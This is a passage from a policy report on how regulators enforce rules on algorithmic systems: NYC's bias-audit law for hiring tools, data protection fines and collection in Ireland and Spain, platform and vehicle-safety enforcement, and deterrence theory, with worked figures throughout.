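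Ahern also describes sandboxes as highly resource-intensive and says they directly help only the few companies admitted. The Federal Network Agency would have nearly a fifth as many posts for its sandbox as for market surveillance. Those posts would be hard to justify for training alone, though the sandbox also exists to help companies.

Participation in a sandbox is voluntary, and companies may choose not to apply. Ahern points out that a sandbox can't relax the rules or give a company a presumption that its system complies, while the company may worry about exposing confidential information. Those that do apply are likely to be the cooperative ones. Officials who learn only from them will see how a hiring tool works when the provider explains it willingly, but will get little practice with a provider that disputes every request. Officials may also find it harder to be strict later with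 a company they have spent months advising. An authority could reduce that risk by rotating staff through the sandbox and assigning any later investigation of the company to someone else.

### Testing whether training works

Of these programmes, only the UNESCO project has published an evaluation. According to the European Commission, 97% of the participants who gave feedback said the training met their needs and expectations, and all of them said the case studies improved their understanding of key concepts. The Commission doesn't state how many people answered. Satisfaction matters because officials who find a course useless won't come back, but it doesn't show whether they can spot a faulty bias report.

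The EDPB counts attendance at its bootcamp, and its legal course lets learners check their own answers. None of these programmes has published a test of audit quality. The German government's draft bill provided for an evaluation of the country's AI supervision, including the Federal Network Agency's work, and that evaluation could include such a test.

The planted-fault method that researchers use on auditors could test whether a training course works. If a course had more applicants than places, the organisers could draw lots to decide who takes it in spring and who waits until autumn. In summer, both groups would audit the same mock hiring tool, with faults that the course did not use as examples. Markers who don't know who has had the training would record which faults each person found, how long the work took and whether the evidence would let somebody else repeat the result. Because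 chance decided who went first, a clear difference between the groups would be good evidence that the course caused it.

The number of participants need not be large. If 40% of untrained officials and 70% of trained ones would find the main fault, the formula used earlier for bias tests gives:

7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.30² ≈ 40 officials in each group

That is 80 people, about one in nine of those who attended the UNESCO project's sessions. If training raised the rate only to 55%, the test would need about 340 people. Testing teams of three would be more realistic but would triple the number of people needed, because each team counts as one result.

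Some of the mock files should contain no serious fault. A course on bias could teach officials to suspect every system, and they would then find more real faults and report more false ones. The markers should count both, since a false accusation takes the authority months of work and may lead to a lost appeal.

A second mock audit a year later would show how quickly the skills fade, and therefore how often refreshers are worthwhile. The organisers could also test whether the expensive parts of the programme, the mock audit and hearing, add anything by giving one group only the 15-hour self-study course and another group the course plus both exercises. If both groups then found the same faults, an authority could drop the exercises and spend most of the training time on real cases instead.

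## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish bias audits of certain software they use in hiring and promotion. State auditors went back to 32 companies that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed and looked for problems it had missed. Their review was a rough test of how well a working regulator checks audits. Researchers have also studied how employers responded and what the published audits contain, so more is known about how this law works in practice than about any other requirement to audit AI.

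### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The notice must come at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool.

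These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although most employers rent the software from a provider. The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. The law therefore relies on private audits that must be disclosed, and the government's only examination is the agency's check that employers have met their duties.

The law covers a tool only if it carries a lot of weight in the decision. Under the agency's rules, this means the employer relies on the score or ranking alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that interviews the top ten of 300 applicants purely because of their rank is covered. An employer that used the same software but gave the ranking the same weight as work experience would have no duties under the law.

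Auditors report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not report results by age, so an audit under this law would not help the older applicant in the earlier example. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the audit of a tool that selects applicants must give each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it but may have broken other laws against discrimination.

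If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply, and 75 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The ten highest scores could still belong to eight men and two women. If an employer interviewed only those ten, the ratio for interviews would be 0.25. That could happen by chance in one vacancy, but the published ratio would still be 1.0 even if it happened in every vacancy.

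### Searching employers' websites

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The search took place in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked everything the students found. The organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, and found two more audit reports.

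Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. These numbers may overstate how common posting was, because the researchers sampled from a list to which they had added employers already known to have published reports. The rest of the list was mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study is weak evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses.

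The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations, only some of which involve a breach. The table adds what an official would need to check in each case.

| Why nothing turned up | Would this be a breach? | What an official would need to check |
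|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No | Which software recruiters use |
| It uses a tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | How much weight the score carries |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong | How recruiters use the score in practice |
| It is still looking for or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool | Date of first use |
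| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if it uses a covered tool | The auditor's report or contract |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned | Copies of the messages |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous | The website itself |

The agency can check only the last of these from outside the company. To check the others, it needs the employer's cooperation or the power to compel answers.

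Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but nobody verified this. One of the other three used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. The law may have changed how some employers hire without producing any audits, an effect that a count of published reports would not show.

Some employers may also have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, but audit professionals in a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool. This evidence is a good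 reason not to treat the published ratios as typical, though it can't establish how often employers withhold results.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city appeared to have no central collection and some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

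In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. In the earlier study, only nine out of 386 ratios were that low, but most of the difference could come from counting audits instead of individual ratios. An audit may report 20 or more ratios, one for each group and combination of groups. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about 38% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The later study also covered many more audits. All of its low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

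The researchers' main concern was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. For example, if a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex, the published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. The ratio would be 0.72 if all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, and 1.12 if all 50 were women whom it selected.

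Gerchick and colleagues worked out such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

The law requires auditors to report how many applicants are missing from the calculation, but not how many of those the tool selected. Reporting the second number could narrow these ranges. In the example, if the tool had selected 22 of the 50 missing applicants, at most 28 of them could be rejected women. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could then be no lower than 0.79.

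The source of the data was another weakness. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, which the law lets auditors pool from several employers. Pooling helps with the small samples that make bias tests unreliable, but readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. One of them used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats applicants, and in another every group had exactly the same selection rate.

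Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This exclusion has a statistical reason, but it often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the results. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, a fifth of the impact ratios were missing for this reason.

Many audits had faults that an official could notice without statistical training. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when every group is compared with the one that did best. Some tables gave a selection rate that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections beside it.

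### The State Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential cases. The 17 cases are unproven, and one company may account for more than one of them, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. A count of one also looks implausibly low given Gerchick and colleagues' findings, since most of the audits they read omitted the date of first use.

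The agency received very few complaints over the two years and had not checked whether 311, the city's general telephone line, was passing them on, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested 311 with calls about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. It doesn't give the number of calls, so the exact percentage may mean little, but 311 clearly isn't handling these calls properly.

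The agency acknowledged that it had limited technical skill. It had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help it evaluate tools, but did not consistently ask for that help when deciding whether the law covered a tool. Its reviewers also did not use the agency's formal "Enforcement Workbook".

### Why enforcement was weak

The evidence is clearest for poor review as a cause, because the agency and the Comptroller looked at the same companies under the same law. The agency found one problem and the Comptroller found at least 17. Employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered can't explain that difference. Neither law firm's summary lists the 17, so it is unclear how many required technical knowledge to spot. If they resembled the faults in the 116 audits, a reviewer with a checklist and a calculator would have caught many of them. Better procedures might then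 have helped as much as more specialists, at much lower cost.

**Reliance on complaints.** Fixing the telephone line would help less than the 75% figure suggests. Even if three out of four complaints were misdirected, the true number was only about four times "very few", and people could also complain online. The larger problem is that applicants usually learn about the tool from the notice, so an employer that breaks the law by not sending one also keeps them from knowing they have anything to complain about.

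The Comptroller also found that the instructions were unclear, which may have led some applicants to give up. But even a well-informed applicant who sees no notice faces the same uncertainty as the Cornell students.

Better reviews of published audits would not reach employers that have decided the law doesn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that assigns job seekers a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. The agency would then no longer need to investigate how much weight each recruiter gives the result. That narrow test comes from the agency's own rules, which interpret a broader phrase in the law, so the agency could probably widen it without the City Council. The EU's AI Act already starts from a system's intended purpose, although a provider can still argue that its tool is exempt.

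Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, effective in October 2027, that draws on New York City's but covers any tool whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. It requires employers to notify applicants but not to commission bias audits. More applicants should therefore learn that software assessed them, but the notices won't show whether the software treats groups differently.

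It is less clear what the New York agency may demand from an employer that claims to be exempt. Wright and colleagues found that Local Law 144 gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, says the agency's commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it says this when explaining how the agency enforces consumer protection law. If that authority extends to hiring tools, the agency could require an employer to produce its recruiters' instructions and interview records; otherwise, it can do little more than request them.

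The maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day is low for a large company, but the evidence doesn't show that the amount was the main problem. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. A higher maximum would not have changed much for employers that had almost no chance of being fined.

Publishing a low impact ratio, on the other hand, could draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, or give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues argue that some lawyers may therefore advise clients that withholding an audit is safer than posting it. They suggest that a discrimination case could cost much more than the city's penalties. But the one settled case they cite, over software that rejected all older applicants, cost the company $365,000,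 which is less than the $547,500 that a year of maximum daily fines could reach in theory. Withholding is less expensive mainly because the city wasn't collecting any fines.

### The city's response

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions to handle them, and write down its policies and procedures. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate". The demonstrations could matter most, because they would let officials check employers' claims instead of relying only on what employers choose to publish. They would also require staff, or colleagues from the city's technology office, who know what to ask about the rankings a provider shows them.

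The agency has gained resources since then. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for investigations that depend on data. The firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. However, the agency will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and other priorities, including hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

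In October 2026, Levine appeared at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he had given a speech the week before on the administration's strategy, which emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is one of the few written specifically for AI, so enforcing it would be an obvious place to start.

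In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, and the only events it listed were three roundtables from May 2023. It mentioned no fines or other action against an employer. The page is weak evidence of what the agency is doing, because DCWP need not announce cases on it, but it does suggest that the outreach the Comptroller found lacking had yet to resume there.

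The Comptroller could measure progress by repeating the comparison with a new sample of companies. The agency's reviews would have improved if its staff found most of the problems that state auditors found. The sample should include employers that have published nothing, because a review limited to posted audits would again miss every company that had wrongly decided it was exempt.

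## Enforcement records in data protection, platform and vehicle safety law

The New York State Comptroller could measure what the city's agency had missed because both reviewed the same 32 companies. Few regulators have had their work checked this way, and most have only their own records of complaints, decisions and fines. In data protection, those records go back to 2018, which is long enough to estimate the enforcement gap, the difference between what a law requires an authority to do and what the authority actually does.

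The gap can be measured in at least five ways, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | Workload, and whether an authority acts without a complaint | A rise may come from more complaints, not more breaches or more effort |
| Time to decision | How long a breach can continue | An authority looks fast if it closes easy cases first, because unfinished cases don't count |
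| Share of cases ending in a sanction | Willingness to punish | Authorities define a "case" differently, and a low share may reflect weak complaints or good settlements |
| Money collected | Whether penalties cost companies anything | One large fine outweighs hundreds of small ones, and payment may arrive years later |
| Breaches corrected | Whether people are better protected | Often only the authority that ordered the correction has checked it |

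All five leave out breaches that nobody found, so the true gap is wider than any of them suggests.

### Fines across Europe in 2025

The European Data Protection Board's *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, lists 2,161 fines in 30 countries, totalling €1.161 billion. The report's text gives €1.146 billion, but the country figures add up to the higher amount. The table compares seven of the countries.

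| Country | Fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

Slovakia ranks first by number of fines and Ireland by value, so which regulator counts as "toughest" depends on the measure. Totals also depend on a few cases. Ireland's €530 million fine against TikTok made up 46% of the value of all fines in Europe that year. Without it, Ireland's total would have been €773,000, slightly less than Bulgaria's. In Germany, two fines against one telecoms company accounted for €45 million of the €48 million total.

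Several of the cases the board describes took one to four years. The Irish inquiry into TikTok ran from September 2021 to April 2025. National authorities finished some cases much sooner. The board lists only a selection of cases, so an average taken from it would be unreliable.

One of the quicker cases closely resembles a complaint about a high-risk AI system. A finance company in Hamburg used an algorithm to reject credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings, without human involvement. When the customers asked for an explanation, the company didn't give an adequate one. The Hamburg authority fined it €492,000 in a case that the board dates to 2024–2025. The breaches, including the missing explanations, concerned the customers' rights over automated decisions, so the authority didn't need to prove that the algorithm was biased.

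### Ireland and Spain

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore leads such cases against many of the largest technology companies, which have their main EU establishments in Ireland. The DPC's staff grew from 213 in early 2024 to 251 a year later, according to Kroet's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role*. By the end of 2025 it had 295 staff, and its funding for that year was €29.1 million.

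Those figures for 2025 come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which also records 16,160 new cases, up from 11,091 in 2024. The commission attributes part of its workload to people who use AI tools to write complaints, which adds to the volume of documents and often produces inaccurate or invalid requests. Its "cases" also include requests for advice, and only 3,385 went on to the complaint-handling process. The increase in cases therefore doesn't necessarily mean that organisations broke the law more often.

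Spain's agency received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before and the most in its history, according to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims* (2026). The article reports €48.1 million in sanctions, slightly more than the board's figure, possibly because the agency also enforces rules outside the GDPR.

Spain imposed about one fine for every 95 complaints. Ireland imposed one for every 846, or one for every 4,040 if all its cases are counted. The difference is large, though the ratios are rough because the two countries may count complaints differently and some fines follow inquiries that did not begin with a complaint. A Spanish business that breaks the rules is more likely to receive a modest fine, while a multinational in Ireland faces a small number of very large ones.

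A national AI authority's work will probably look more like Spain's, because it will supervise many providers and employers of different sizes. The AI Office will supervise a few dozen large model providers, so its work will look more like Ireland's.

At the end of 2025, one of the 21 members of the Irish commission's senior team headed regulatory technology and another ran the commission's own IT, while several headed inquiries, complaints or legal work. These job titles are limited evidence of how many staff can examine software, because technical staff may work at lower levels.

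### How much of the money Ireland has collected

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a public list last updated in April 2026, shows the status of every fine since 2020. It has 35 entries, a few of which combine two decisions.

| Size of fine | Entries | Collected | Under appeal | Not yet confirmed by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 23 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| €1 million or more | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
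| All | 35 | 21 | 12 | 2 |
| Total value | €4,038 million | €20.1 million | €4,018 million | €0.1 million |

The commission has collected 60% of its fines by number but only 0.5% by value. Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million payment by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Schools, councils, charities and banks have generally paid, while nearly all the fines against large technology companies are still in court.

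The total has grown since April. By September 2026 the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). In early November, The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reported Google's court challenge. A week later, The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) reported Tinder's challenge to a decision made only a month earlier.

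Much of the delay comes from Irish law, which makes a fine payable only after a court confirms it. If the organisation doesn't appeal, the commission applies to the Circuit Court for confirmation, then sends a notice that requires payment within 28 days. The commission can't collect anything while an appeal is pending. Fines go to the state, so the commission has no budgetary reason to collect them.

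A large company can gain from the wait even if it expects to lose, unless a court adds interest to the fine. At 3% simple interest, €530 million earns about €80 million in five years, which would pay for a lot of legal work.

Annual collection figures are easy to misread because money collected in one year may come from fines imposed earlier. TheStory.ie's *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected*, which uses data released under freedom-of-information law, reports that companies have paid €582,500 of the €652 million in fines from 2024. That sum is almost certainly the money that arrived during 2024, because it exactly matches the total of three older fines, on a health company, a care provider and Ireland's Department of Health. The only fine from 2024 that the country's Data Protection Commission lists as collected is €40,000 from Maynooth University. The article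 also understates payment of the 2020 fines, counting €75,000 of €785,000 as paid, although the commission's list marks every fine from that year as collected.

### Why the appeals take so long

The commission told TheStory.ie that many of the fines depended on a case about WhatsApp, and that it considered none of them uncollectable. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) sets out the history of that case.

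| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | The Irish commission opens an investigation into WhatsApp's openness with users |
| December 2020 | It sends a draft decision to other countries' authorities, and some object |
| 2021 | The European Data Protection Board settles the dispute and requires changes, including to the fine |
| August 2021 | The Irish commission fines WhatsApp €225 million |
| December 2022 | The EU's General Court rules that WhatsApp can't challenge the board's decision |
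| February 2026 | The Court of Justice rules that it can, and sends the case back |

The regulators took 32 months to fine WhatsApp. The courts then spent four and a half years deciding whether the company could bring its case, and the General Court still has to decide whether it broke the law.

The ruling affects much more than WhatsApp's €225 million fine. The European Data Protection Board's annual report lists six other pending actions by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok against the Board's decisions in Irish cases. Judging by their subjects, these actions correspond to fines of about €2.35 billion. Adding WhatsApp's fine brings the total to €2.57 billion, or 64% of the money under appeal in Ireland. The companies can now argue the merits in Luxembourg as well as in Dublin.

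The Irish courts have also had to settle basic procedure. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine imposed in October 2024. In June 2025 the High Court directed that four preliminary issues be decided first, essentially about what kind of appeal a fined company may bring. As of October 2026, an appeal on those issues was going to the Supreme Court, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). Once the court has ruled, later appeals should move faster. Authorities that fine companies under the AI Act may also find their first cases slow, because nobody has tested the new procedures.

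Courts have not always let companies wait. When Meta persuaded the High Court to pause one appeal until the WhatsApp case ended, the commission challenged the pause and won in May 2025. In June 2026, the High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). In the UK, TikTok dropped its appeal against a 2023 fine and agreed to pay, according to *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (The News International, 2026).

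An appeal can raise a fine. A Danish court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping personal data too long, basing the amount on the company's own turnover. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice for guidance and then used the turnover of the whole corporate group. This raised the fine to about €200,700, roughly what the Danish authority had originally proposed. The case ran from 2018 to 2025.

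### Whether companies corrected the breach

A changed practice usually matters more to the people whose data is at stake than a payment to the state. The Irish commission's annual report describes two cases in which it checked whether the practice had changed.

Sligo County Council had used cameras and number-plate recognition at some sites without a proper legal basis. In November 2024 the commission fined it €29,500, banned the processing at several locations and ordered changes. Officials inspected the cameras and control rooms in June 2025, and by September the commission had confirmed that the council complied. As of April 2026, a court had not yet confirmed the fine. Measured by money collected, the case would count as a failure, although the council had corrected the breach months earlier.

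Maynooth University reported a breach of staff email accounts in November 2018. The commission decided the case six years later. The university then took about two months to report on its new security measures, which the commission accepted in April 2025. Measuring only the time after the decision would leave out most of the delay.

TikTok's case had the opposite result. The commission ordered the company to bring its transfers of European users' data to China into line with the law within six months or stop them. TikTok told the High Court that compliance would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025, after a four-day hearing, the court suspended the orders on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. The ruling of June 2026 left the fine in place but required the commission to reconsider the ban. The commission has so far won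 on liability as well as the fine, but the transfers continue, and according to Stanciuc they can do so while it reconsiders the ban.

An AI authority that orders a provider to withdraw a hiring tool should expect the provider to make the same argument about irreversible cost. The authority will need evidence that the tool breaks the law and that leaving it in use during an appeal would harm applicants.

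### Clearview AI

Enforcement is harder still when a company has no office in the regulator's country. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search service from billions of photos copied from the internet. In May 2022 the UK's ICO fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, the Upper Tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal.

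France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI €20 million in October 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France and to delete the data it already held. In 2023 it added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. A larger fine has little effect on a company that has no assets the authority can seize and doesn't need the country's customers. An authority has more leverage over a provider that sells hiring software to European employers, because it can act against the product and its users.

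### Platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act divides supervision of online platforms between the European Commission, which oversees the largest, and a coordinator in each country. Germany placed its coordinator inside the Federal Network Agency. By February 2026, nearly two years after the law took full effect, the coordinator had imposed no sanctions on any provider based or legally represented in Germany, according to a government reply in the Bundestag.

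The agency had about 34 full-time posts, out of some 3,033, for supervision under the platform law and the AI Act. The members of parliament who asked the questions cited 884 reports to the coordinator's complaint portal in 2024. The coordinator doesn't judge whether individual posts are illegal and acts only when a platform breaches its own duties, so many of those reports may not have involved anything it could punish. The government's answer doesn't include the number of open investigations, so it is impossible to tell whether the regulator was taking its time over cases or not pursuing them.

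In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, charging the social network X €120 million over the design of its paid "blue checkmark", its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023. Since this case against one very large company took two years, the absence of German sanctions after a similar time is less surprising, though it would be harder to excuse after four or five years.

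Outside pressure on the German coordinator is also limited. Because the coordinator is independent, the government does not plan to evaluate its work. But the coordinator must publish activity reports, and parliament and the federal audit office can examine it. An audit like the New York Comptroller's would be a good use of that power.

### Vehicle safety

Car regulators can press for a recall, so their records come closer to measuring whether problems get fixed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021, after cars using it had crashed into stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the case and opened a new one into whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had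 since crashed.

Vehicle safety enforcement would have looked successful in December 2023 if measured by the number of recalls. AI authorities will have the same difficulty measuring success when a provider corrects a hiring tool through an update.

In 2023 the US transportation department's inspector general found that NHTSA's defects office was missing its own targets for timely investigations. In February 2025 the agency dismissed about 4% of its workforce, including people who worked on automated driving. It still opened an investigation that October into about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations by cars using the company's more advanced driving software.

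The new case doesn't show that the dismissals were harmless, because opening an investigation takes far less work than finishing one. If the dismissals slowed the agency, the delay would appear in the time taken to reach a decision, and only a year or more later.

### Whether more staff means more enforcement

Ireland offers a simple test because its Data Protection Commission grew quickly. The 2024 inquiry figures in the table come from a press release reproduced in *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (Dissent, 2025). The 2025 figure covers only "large-scale" inquiries, so the two years may not be exactly comparable.

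| Irish commission | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at year end | 251 | 295 | +18% |
| New cases | 11,091 | 16,160 | +46% |
| Cases concluded | 10,510 | 11,734 | +12% |
| Complaints concluded | 2,357 | 2,569 | +9% |
| Cross-border complaints concluded | 145 | 208 | +43% |
| Direct marketing investigations concluded | 146 | 275 | +88% |
| Inquiries concluded | 11 | 4 | −64% |
| Fines imposed | €652 million | €531 million | −19% |

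Routine work rose with staff, though the number of cases concluded grew more slowly than the workforce. Large inquiries and fines fell. One could cite the marketing investigations as evidence that extra staff increase enforcement, or the inquiries as evidence of the opposite.

One year is too short to decide between them. The four inquiries that ended in 2025 have reference numbers from 2019 and 2021, so staff who joined in 2025 can have had little influence on them. New staff also need training first. With only four to 11 inquiries a year, a few decisions that slip from December to January can change the result.

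The backlog is a better reason to think that staff numbers matter, because it almost certainly includes work that more people could do. At the end of 2024, the commission had 89 statutory inquiries on hand, 53 of them cross-border, according to the law firm William Fry. At the 2024 rate of 11 a year, it would need about eight years to finish them, even if it opened no more. In 2025, new cases also exceeded concluded ones by about 4,400.

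Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. Ireland's authority, with 295 staff, imposed four fines in 2025, while Slovakia's imposed 542 that averaged less than €900. A fine of that size and a four-year inquiry into TikTok require such different amounts of work that fines per employee would be meaningless. A fair comparison would need similar cases, the same definition of a complaint and several years of staff data.

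Some procedural delays would remain however many investigators an authority had. In a cross-border case, the lead authority must share its draft with every authority concerned and try to resolve their objections. The board did not have to issue any binding decisions in 2025, which it regards as a sign that authorities now agree more easily. If so, the regulators' part of a case may get shorter. But in the WhatsApp case, more than 60% of the time between the start of the investigation and the 2026 ruling passed after the fine. More data analysts would not help at that stage, though more litigators might.

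A regulator may also lack the political will to act against companies that employ many people in its country. One dispute is consistent with this. In 2022 the board directed the Irish commission to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled sensitive data. The commission challenged the instruction in court, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

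The commission may have objected to another body deciding how it uses its staff, which is a reasonable concern for an independent authority with a backlog. Its record also counts against the theory that it protects these companies. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, mostly on them, opposed TikTok's request to suspend the orders, and appealed when Meta won a delay. There is therefore little evidence, at least since 2021, that it lacks the will to enforce the law.

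The Irish commission prefers to settle complaints. It argues in its annual report that an amicable outcome is often best for the individual if the problem poses no risk to them or arose from a misunderstanding. It says most complaints about access to data stem from another dispute, such as a falling-out with an employer, a disagreement over money or poor customer service. Settling these complaints leaves staff more time for serious risks. In 2025 the commission notified other European authorities of 163 amicable resolutions, up from 115.

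It also sends officials to visit organisations that ignore it. They made 13 visits in 2025, including to restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office. Some businesses had closed, and some owners cooperated once an official explained their duties. A fine would probably have taken longer and achieved no more.

This defence is convincing when a person wants a copy of a file, but weaker when the same fault affects many people who don't know about it. If an employer settled the older applicant's complaint by having a recruiter reread the CV, the applicant might be satisfied, but the tool would go on ranking other older people lower. A settlement may also leave no public record, unlike a formal reprimand, and the Irish commission takes earlier reprimands into account when it considers tougher action. An AI authority could still settle such a complaint quickly, as long as the provider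 first hands over its test results by age and agrees to a retest.

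## The theory of graded penalties

Since the 1960s, economists and legal scholars have studied how large a fine must be before a company decides to comply. Enforcement records show only which fines authorities imposed. This research explains why lawmakers grade penalties instead of setting one very high fine for every violation.

### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed the basic rule. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives, and he meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as theft. A company that cares only about its average profit will therefore comply when:

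detection probability × fine > gain from the breach

Detection probability means the chance that an authority finds the breach and punishes it. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool saves €200,000 a year by not checking for or correcting age bias. On the assumptions used earlier for Germany, the authority audits about 1.4% of systems a year. If an audit finds the breach 70% of the time, the yearly detection probability is 0.014 × 0.70, or about 1%, and the fine has to exceed about €20 million to deter the breach. If the legal ceiling is €15 million, the provider still gains an average of about €50,000 a year by breaking the law, even if the authority always imposes the maximum.

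Doubling the number of audits would reduce the necessary fine to about €10 million, which the law allows. A small provider is harder to deter. With a turnover of €40 million and a cap of 3%, it faces a fine of at most €1.2 million, so the probability of detection must be about 17% to deter it.

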